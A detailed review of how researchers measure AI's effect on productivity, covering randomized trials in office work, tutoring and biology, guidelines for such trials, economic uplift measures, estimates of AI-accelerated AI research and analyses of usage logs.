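The 8% is uncertain. Its *p*-value of about 0.04 implies an interval from under 1% to roughly 15% a year, which compounds over five years to a cut of anywhere from 2% to more than half. Merali extends the central figure over a decade to predict a 20% rise in US productivity, so that prediction relies heavily on one estimate.

To measure quality, Merali had experienced professionals grade written and analytical tasks out of seven. People without AI averaged 3.52, and people with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. Models working alone improved steadily with training computation, and the best averaged over 6. People given the strongest models therefore produced worse work, on average, than those models did alone.

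Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. However, a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so many could have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged. They may not have realised that the model's answer was better than their own. They may also have given the model incomplete instructions, as many participants in the medical trial did. The translators did produce better work with stronger models, so users don't always prevent a better model from improving the result.

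Both experiments used a simple chat window. In the later one, AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but only $0.34 on tasks that involved several steps in other software, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Today's agents can operate such software themselves, so the gain on those tasks is probably larger now.

### AI tutors in schools

Two trials of AI tutors published in 2026 found gains of very different sizes. The larger gain was in Sierra Leone, where Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 maths classrooms. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini tutor in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, had students work with the tutor in pairs, and then led a class discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms (interval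 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and an outside company wrote and ran the tests.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains in a two-year trial with students who were behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in randomly chosen grades practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available beside each exercise. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

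AI help can also set students back. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

The tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee both guided students and rarely or never gave them answers, so something else probably explains the difference in results. To predict a tutor's effect in another school, a reader would need to know why the results differ.

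Students in Sierra Leone used the tutor far more. Their teachers built lessons around it, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor is ready for a keen student but "most students don't use it that way."

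The comparison groups also differed. In Sierra Leone, which has a shortage of qualified teachers, the other classrooms had ordinary lessons. In Tennessee, the other students already had small-group teaching and often other maths software, so there was less room for improvement.

The difference in results may also partly reflect which students took part. In Sierra Leone, students who started with better maths gained more, by 0.195 for each standard deviation of starting skill. A student one standard deviation below average would therefore have gained only about 0.06, much the same as the struggling students in Tennessee. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the tutors could differ less than the headline figures imply. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since Sierra Leone's interval includes the Tennessee result.

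These results don't show how much the AI contributed. The classrooms in Sierra Leone also got tablets or computers, pair work and a new lesson structure, and Google and Fab AI describe the result as the effect of the whole package. The gains in Tennessee were about what earlier studies would predict for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. To isolate the tutor's effect, a trial would have to give both groups the same devices, lessons and practice, and turn the AI on for only one.

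### Cost and delay

A trial with people can cost about as much as building a benchmark. The organiser's article for METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, cost $0.4 million to build, and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Rerunning a benchmark is cheap, but models often surpass the experts on it within months, and the benchmark can then no longer show that the models are safe.

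Staffing limited the trial more than money did. Four people worked on it for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. The organiser expects later trials to go faster but still thinks good people to run them are harder to find than money.

Delay is a bigger problem. AI companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. The laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after that. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these were released, so the result reflects a changing set of models. The model also changed in Sierra Leone, where Gemini 3.0 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last three weeks.

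The organiser proposes running a large trial about every six months and testing each new model with benchmarks in between. If a trial revealed a danger, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't take back the downloaded copies.

Adding another model to a trial adds little expense once participants have been recruited, but finding out which model helps more requires another group of people. The groups have to be large when success is rare. If a model doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Even comparing one model against no AI would therefore take more than four times as many people as Active Site recruited.

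### What goes wrong, and the new guidelines

Cheating was a common worry among the 16 people Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026). Patients in the control group of a drug trial can't easily get hold of the drug, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. Active Site blocked AI on participants' study laptops and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the group without AI still admitted using it occasionally. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Other teams have separated the groups physically or offered an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to cheating without penalty and researchers could drop their data.

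The AI can also change without warning. One interviewee noticed that a model began refusing more requests partway through the work, and the researchers could no longer access the old version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants have different versions at the same time, the result is harder to interpret.

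Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have AI. Those who have it may try harder because they expect it to help, or check its work less carefully. Researchers can hide who had AI from the people who grade the results, as Active Site did.

Safety studies can test only a few of the ways someone might cause harm, and finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Outsiders also can't see all the evidence. The interviewees did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, because of security or commercial concerns, and company reports often leave out basic facts such as whether participants had a day or a week.

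*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) proposes 33 guidelines as common standards. They cover construct, internal and external validity, the strength of the statistical evidence, and transparency. Under these guidelines, researchers should keep the model version fixed, monitor AI use in the control group, and choose the subgroups they will compare before they see any data.

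The guidelines also include a template for claims, in which researchers state the people and tasks, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. For the Active Site trial, the claim might read: "Among novices with almost no laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 AI models changed the rate of success on three core tasks by a factor of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks." A claim in this form is much harder to mistake for a general conclusion about AI and biological weapons.

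Under another guideline, researchers would treat a new claim about AI's impact as well supported only if *p* < 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05. Merali's finding that translators work faster with stronger models would meet this threshold, at 0.001, as would the medical trial's finding that people with chatbots named fewer relevant conditions. The Sierra Leone gain (0.029) and the 8% yearly improvement in office work (0.04) would count only as suggestive evidence.

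The stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make trials bigger and slower. Detecting the same doubling from 6.6% would take about 540 people per group instead of 320. The stricter threshold may be the wrong choice for a safety question, since missing a real danger could do more harm than a false alarm. Nobody yet knows whether studies that follow the guidelines are more reliable.

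## From time saved to value produced

Suppose a well-run trial shows that AI halves the time developers need to write code. They won't necessarily get twice as much done, because coding is only part of their job. The measured speedup also applies only to the tasks in the trial, and AI will change which tasks developers do. Because code takes less time to write, they will write more of it, including code that wasn't worth writing before.

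To deal with this, METR distinguishes between old tasks, which a person would do on a typical day without AI, and new tasks, which the same person chooses once AI is available. (Some of the new tasks may not involve AI at all.) This gives three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
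- Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI, divided by the value of a day's work without it, when the person can choose different tasks in each case.

### Why value lies in between

Under some simplifying assumptions, the measures always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose the uplift on old tasks is 1.5x. With AI, a person could finish the old day's work in two-thirds of a day, then do half as much again in the remaining third. That would produce 1.5 times the old value, and the person could choose more valuable work instead.

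To find the upper limit, suppose the uplift on new tasks is 3x, so a day of the new work would take three days without AI. Before AI, the person could have spent one day doing a third of that work, for a third of its value. They did the old tasks instead, so a day of those must have been worth at least a third as much. A day of the new work is therefore worth at most three times a day of the old.

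Cunningham and Whitfill prove this in *Formal Uplift* (2026). Their proof requires that people divide their time to produce the most value, that they know how much AI speeds up each task, and that doing twice as much of everything produces twice the value.

The result comes from the theory of price indices. To measure how a fall in prices affects the cost of living, a statistician can price the goods people bought before or after the change. Using the earlier purchases understates the benefit because it leaves out switching to whatever became cheaper, while using the later ones overstates it because people would not have bought so much of those goods at the old prices. The economist Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change lies between the two estimates. METR's version uses the time a task takes in place of a price.

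### Documents and pull requests

METR illustrates this with a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, the work that used to fill an eight-hour day would take six hours, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. The work that now fills the day would take 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. The uplift in value is somewhere between the two, depending on how useful the extra pull requests are. For example, if value is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

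In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| | Pull requests 2x faster | Pull requests 5x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Day's work without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
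| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

The measures differ more when some tasks speed up much more than others. If one kind of work becomes five times faster, two researchers could both measure time perfectly and still report gains of 67% and 200% for the same engineer.

The value formula in this example is only one possibility. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) calculates how much output rises when a tenth of someone's work becomes five times faster, for different elasticities of substitution. The elasticity is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace another.

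| Elasticity | Gain if the faster tasks took 10% of time before AI | Gain if they take 10% of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

The columns run in opposite directions because people reallocate their time. If the faster tasks can't replace other work, people spend less time on them after the speedup, so tasks that take 10% of the day now must have taken about 36% before. If the elasticity is 2, people spend more time on the faster tasks, so 10% now means only about 2% before. A study that records only how people spend their time today therefore can't distinguish a gain of 9% from one of 40%. Researchers who know the shares both before and after AI can work out the elasticity, provided people divide their time sensibly.

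### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a fairly low-value task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison with a Cadillac that suddenly costs the same as a Toyota. Buyers who switch to the Cadillac are better off, but by less than the old price difference, because they never thought the Cadillac was worth that much more.

*Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began building apps for personal use once Claude Code could produce a working one in a single attempt. Apps that would have taken him months now took minutes. But he had done almost no personal software development before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him compared with the effort they would have taken.

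Suppose an app takes 100 hours to build without AI and two hours with it, and is worth five hours of its owner's time. Someone who builds ten of them with AI gains a net 30 hours' worth of value. Uplift on new tasks would be 980 hours saved, while uplift on old tasks would be zero because the person built no apps before.

A few hours a week on such tasks can account for most of an uplift estimate. In its survey report, METR describes an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9x. But the website may be hardly more valuable than what the academic would otherwise have done in those four hours, in which case the uplift in value is close to 1x. Cunningham and Whitfill think this may partly explain why workers report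 being two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

Some work that people do only because of AI is clearly useful, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic hadn't assigned an engineer to spend four years on this work, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than that much of an engineer's time.

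### Which measure a study captures

The tasks in trials like METR's fall somewhere between those developers would do without AI and those they would do with it, because developers choose them without knowing whether they will get AI. In the early-2025 trial, AI didn't seem to change which tasks developers chose, so its effects on speed and value were probably similar. In the follow-up, developers withheld some tasks, so the tasks in the trial no longer matched what they would do with AI freely available.

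Transcript studies cover only the tasks people brought to the AI, including some they wouldn't have done without it. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes four times as fast with AI for half the day and spends the other half in meetings. The transcripts would show a 4x uplift, but the uplift across all the researcher's work is 2.5x. The increase in value may be smaller still if some of the work was only worth doing with AI. Of eight pull requests METR checked from one staff member, 3.5 were work that person wouldn't have done without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken unassisted.

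The same problem affects estimates based on finished code. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

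A survey's wording affects what it measures. "How much faster does AI make you?" could refer to the old tasks or the new ones, and METR suspects that people who answered Anthropic's surveys had the new ones in mind. Anthropic describes its March 2026 poll as covering projects that employees would have worked on regardless, which should exclude many Cadillac tasks, and the median answer was still about 4x. METR also asked about value directly, for example how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for speed. One would expect the value figures to be lower, although METR had expected a bigger gap.

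The ordering may not hold when people misjudge AI or choose tasks for other reasons, such as enjoyment or a wish to learn the tools. Suppose AI makes pull requests take 25% longer, but the engineer in METR's first example enjoys using it and spends six hours a day on them. The day's output becomes two documents and 4.8 pull requests. The uplift is 0.89x on old tasks and 0.85x on new tasks, but value falls to 0.77x, below both. This is a realistic worry because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The boundaries between tasks are also often unclear, and dividing the work differently can give different uplifts.

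### From eight times the code to research value

Counts of finished work don't depend on anyone's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. But a count can rise by more than any of the three measures. In METR's example, pull requests became five times faster to produce and the engineer produced five times as many, but value rose only 2.24x.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

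In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. The calculation uses a production function, an equation economists use to relate the amounts of different inputs to total output. The simplest common version, called Cobb–Douglas, gives

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

where *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Other work includes thinking, writing and running experiments. If code increases by a factor *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, then

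uplift = *M*^*β*

When researchers spend half their time on coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83x. AI is then as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything, which is better than having 2.83 times as many researchers.

The answer is sensitive to *β*. The uplift would be 1.87x if researchers spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.29x if they spent 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable, and thinks a more thorough analysis should try other values.

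One might expect the answer to depend just as much on how well code can substitute for other work, but it hardly does. Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general production function that allows for different elasticities:

| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
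| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they respond by spending nearly all their time coding. A much smaller speedup is then enough to produce eight times as much code, but it applies to more of their day. The overall benefit is therefore almost the same in both cases.

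They cancel so closely partly by luck, because the uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight. For a 30-fold rise, the same equations give an uplift of 3.5x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5x at an elasticity of 2.

Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, reports that the number of changes merged each day at Anthropic passed 30,000 in September, up from about 2,500 in May. That twelvefold rise shouldn't be put into Kwa's formula, because it counts changes instead of lines and covers the whole company instead of the average person. Anthropic also wrote on its engineering blog that the latent demand for merging code is practically infinite. If more code is merged each time merging gets easier, the latest additions may be worth very little.

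### How much of the code counts

The calculation treats a line of code in 2026 as equivalent to a line in 2024. Kwa considers several ways this could be wrong.

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa models the two kinds of code separately, the uplift falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

AI may also write longer code to do the same thing. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and their AI-assisted changes added about 1.83 times as many lines, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If the same is true at Anthropic, eight times the code is equivalent to about 4.4 times, and the uplift is between 1.84x and 2.08x after allowing for routine code. The 1.83 figure is shaky because it comes from a few people using much older models. Kwa also doubts that longer code explains most of the increase.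 Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters.

Finally, some of the code may come from "Cadillac tasks", elaborate work that people probably wouldn't do without AI. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to diagram all the dependencies in a project, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. The model accounts for extra code being worth less than the first lines, but not for people writing code because they enjoy it.

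After weighing these problems, Kwa puts the uplift at about 2.5x as a central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first developer trial, agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of what remains has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. The simple formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6x.

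Rush's objection seems right about the 2x threshold, because fairly modest corrections bring the estimate below it. But correcting some of the omissions would raise the estimate. If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything besides coding, the simple estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers divide their time and having reviewers estimate how much of a sample of AI-written code is necessary.

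### From researchers to the whole lab

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and experiments need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a rough formula for the pace of AI research and development:

pace = researcher speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If researchers become 2.83 times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the pace rises by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x.

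AI models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which faster researchers don't directly increase. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs. On that assumption, overall progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast (⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓).

| | All code counts equally | AI code is 1.83 times as long |
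|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8x | 4.4x |
| Researcher uplift | 2.83x | 2.09x |
| Pace of research and development | 1.77x | 1.50x |
| Overall AI progress | 1.5x | 1.3x |

Redwood Research isn't confident about the exponents. It considers an exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 for researcher speed somewhat plausible, which would put the pace of research and development between 1.37x and 2.07x in the first column. Still, these figures show how Anthropic could say in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace while many of its researchers felt several times faster.

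The same reasoning works in reverse, from the pace of progress to researcher uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's autumn assessment that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI is the cause, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, because they account for only part of progress. If researchers and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, researcher uplift must be the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Cotra suggests it may now be about 10x, because the easiest ideas are found first and each further improvement takes more work.

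Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused all of the acceleration (METR tentatively estimates about 80%) and algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, an acceleration of 1.4x implies a researcher uplift of about 2.6x, 2x implies about 6x, and 2.9x implies about 15x.

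## Usage logs and transcripts from deployed AI

To estimate what AI adds to a day's work, researchers need to know what people use it for, and AI providers have the fullest record of that. A chatbot provider can store a user's messages, the time, the model, the account type and a rough location. Agents generate more data, including the tools they used, the files they changed, how long they ran and how many other agents the same person was running.

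Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used such records to study Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Its number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Codex looks marginal or dominant depending on what one counts. The second column of figures below counts tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

| | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
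|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Among individual accounts, fewer than 1% of users generate about a sixth of the text, so statistics weighted by tokens disproportionately reflect a few very heavy users. Token counts are also a poor measure of value. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but surely didn't do 50 times as much research. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* acknowledges that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little.

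Users can keep records too. A developer who saves a coding agent's transcripts also knows whether the code was useful and whether they would have written it without AI, which the provider can't see. But users don't have the provider's access to everyone else's transcripts.

In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations with Claude and a million records from its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from a single week in November 2025, and the conversations covered more than 3,000 work tasks. METR's first developer trial, by comparison, had 246 tasks from 16 people. With a million conversations, the standard error on a share of 50% is only 0.05 percentage points, so nearly all the error comes from who is in the sample and how the conversations are labelled.

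For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously, so it could track use by the hour. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These patterns are unsurprising, which gives some reassurance that the labels reflect real differences in use. A trial or survey would probably struggle to follow so many activities this closely.

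ChatGPT's logs are larger still. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. OpenAI's public data on individual accounts now run to September 2026.

### Labelling conversations that nobody reads

Researchers at these companies mostly can't read the conversations, for privacy reasons. Instead, they have a language model label each conversation by answering a question, such as whether it is about work. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, software in the ChatGPT study removed personal information, models labelled the messages, and researchers then ran pre-approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups.

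Anthropic also leaves out small groups. For example, a figure for one task in one country needs at least 15 conversations from five accounts. Anthropic sorts similar requests into clusters, and each cluster needs at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts.

The labels can be wrong, and errors matter most for uncommon activities. Suppose 5% of conversations are about legal work, and the model mislabels 10% of those and 10% of all others. It will label 14% of all conversations as legal work (4.5% correctly and 9.5% by mistake), nearly three times the true share.

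Anthropic checked its labels against a researcher's on a small set of transcripts, which it had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. People who send feedback may not be typical, and Anthropic claims only that the labels are directionally accurate. OpenAI tested its labels for types of user on its own employees. It labelled more than 90% of engineers as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. The labels may be less accurate for people whose jobs are less clear-cut.

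Anthropic also switched to a newer Claude model for labelling between its September 2025 and January 2026 editions. It has found that such switches usually change the results only modestly, but a difference of a point or two between editions could easily come from the labelling.

### How Anthropic estimated time saved

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) tried to work out how much Claude could add to US productivity. They first had Claude estimate how long the work in each of 100,000 conversations would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took the user with AI.

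They then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US catalogue of what each occupation does, and took the median estimates for each task. By these estimates, the work would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. At the extreme, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum development that Claude estimated would take a person 4.5 hours.

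Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's estimates of how long work takes on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, not much worse than the 0.50 that developers achieved with full knowledge of the project. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. This is a reasonable result for software, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world data to validate the estimates for Claude's conversations, which include the work of lawyers, teachers and managers.

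The estimate of time with AI is probably the weaker of the two, because it leaves out any work people do after the chat ends. A 1.4-hour task shortened by 80% takes about 17 minutes. If the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the total rises to 47 minutes and the speedup falls from 5x to 1.8x.

The last step is to add up the savings across the economy. Claude estimated how each occupation divides its time among its tasks (programmers, for example, spend 23% of theirs writing and maintaining code). Tamkin and McCrory weighted each task by that share and by the occupation's share of all US wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample. METR condenses the calculation into one line. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and those tasks become five times faster, so

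productivity gain ≈ 0.11 × ln 5 = 0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.177

METR puts the gain at roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory assume that AI takes ten years to reach everyone, and spreading a gain of this size over that period gives their headline figure of 1.8% a year.

The logarithm comes from assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. With no substitution, the gain would be only about 10%.

### METR's objection

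METR thinks 17% is probably too high an estimate of the gain in value, although one might expect it to be a lower bound, given the ordering of the three uplift measures and the fact that the O*NET tasks describe work as it was before AI.

Each O*NET task covers many kinds of work. Preparing documents, for example, includes writing invoices, memos, letters and financial statements. Claude might write a memo from supplied source material five times faster than a person, but save much less time on a letter about a delicate dispute that the writer has been handling by phone. The calculation applies the fivefold speedup to the whole category. People will also start producing more of the documents that Claude writes quickly, so those documents will make up more of the logs. The total time people spend on documents may hardly change, and the O*NET categories would not show that the mix of documents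 had shifted.

If Claude speeds up only a fraction *f* of the old work in each category and does nothing for the rest, the gain is about 0.11 × *f* × ln 5.

| Share of old work that Claude speeds up 5x | Productivity gain |
|---|---|
| All of it | 17.7% |
| Half | 8.9% |
| A tenth | 1.8% |

METR doesn't estimate this fraction, and doing so from chat logs would be hard because they don't include the documents people wrote without Claude. METR points out that if people shift their work enough within each category, even an enormous speedup in the logs is compatible with a tiny gain in value.

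In January 2026 Anthropic made a different correction, allowing for Claude's failures, which reduced the estimate from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year. METR's objection also applies to the lower figure, because the objection is about which work gets faster, not how often Claude succeeds.

Some omissions lower the estimate, however. The sample came only from the chatbot, so it missed work that people gave to coding agents, and the calculation holds AI at its 2025 level for a decade. The 17% estimate is therefore a poor forecast, even if METR is right that it overstates what 2025 models could do for the economy.

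### METR's study of its own transcripts

METR tried a similar method on its own staff, using 5,305 transcripts that seven technical employees produced with Claude Code in January 2026. GPT-4o summarised what the agent had done and kept the code changes in full. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the same result. Failed and abandoned requests counted as zero, as did work that existed only because of the agent, such as setting it up or fixing its trivial bugs.

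To measure time spent working with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person had typed a message. A window counted as ten minutes even if the person was running three agents at once, which avoids the double counting that made the time records in METR's follow-up trial unreliable. But if a person spent 40 minutes reading code without typing anything, most of that time would go uncounted, so the method could overstate how much time AI saves people who review carefully.

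The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the largest speedup averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at a time, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Running agents in parallel may explain much of that person's lead, but seven people are too few to be sure. The extra tasks may also have been less valuable.

METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand. Four employees estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one employee estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and issue reports. The judge was typically within a factor of two or three of the human figure, and usually above it. METR concludes that the method can distinguish a speedup of 1x from one of 10x or 100x, but not much more. Nobody did the work by hand, so the human estimates are also guesses, and the judge could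 match them perfectly and still be wrong.

METR treats its results as an upper bound for several reasons. The judge tends to count a session as successful when the user quits without complaining, and it cannot detect when a later session undid the work. It also bases its estimates on a generic engineer, whereas METR's staff specialise and would have been faster. Staff did some low-value tasks only because AI made them easy, and Anthropic's internal survey found the same for 27% of its employees' Claude-assisted work.

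METR also asked several employees how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days. Every answer was lower than the judge's estimate for that person. Developers in METR's first trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, so the employees' answers may also have been too high, and the judge's estimates even more so.

Transcripts cover only part of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher works 4x faster with AI for four hours and spends the other four in meetings, with no speedup, so the overall speedup is only 2.5x.

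The bound is "soft" because AI use outside the coding transcripts can raise the overall uplift above it. If the researcher used a chatbot for two of the other four hours, with a 10x speedup, the day's work would have taken 38 hours without AI (4 × 4 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1). The overall uplift would be 4.75x, higher than the 4x in the coding transcripts. METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

### Which way selection pushes the results

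Usage logs cover only the people who chose to use AI, the tasks they chose to give it, and the part of each task they did with it. The public sees only what the provider chooses to publish. These choices bias the results in different ways.

The people in the logs probably get more out of AI than others would. PPC Land reports that in Anthropic's March 2026 edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same type of task with the same model. An average over current users would therefore be too optimistic for a beginner. The average speedup among the Claude users Anthropic surveyed for its June edition is probably also too high for the workforce as a whole, because about 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

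A dataset can also leave out the heaviest users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* excludes Codex and business accounts, and OpenAI warns that the dataset likely underrepresents technical and business use. The dataset would therefore tend to understate how much work people delegate to AI.

Within any group of users, speedups and success rates in usage logs are too high because people bring Claude the work they expect it to do well and do the rest themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code, but Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on it. Applying the speedup in those sessions to research in general would give too much weight to data analysis.

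Anthropic's January edition shows how much users' choice of tasks could affect estimates of capability. It plotted Claude's success rate against the time a person would need, much as METR does for its time horizons. Success fell to 50% at 3.5 hours for API records and, by extrapolation, at about 19 hours for chatbot conversations. METR's benchmark gave 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best comparison because the sample was taken just before Opus 4.5 came out. Some of the difference is real, because a person in a conversation can correct Claude. But Anthropic warns that if users avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rates overstate what Claude could do across all tasks.

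The same selection can hide improvements in models. Suppose an old model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and users bring it four easy tasks for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 80%. A new model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, so users trust it with more and bring it three hard tasks for every two easy ones. Its overall success rate is 74%, although it is better at both kinds of task.

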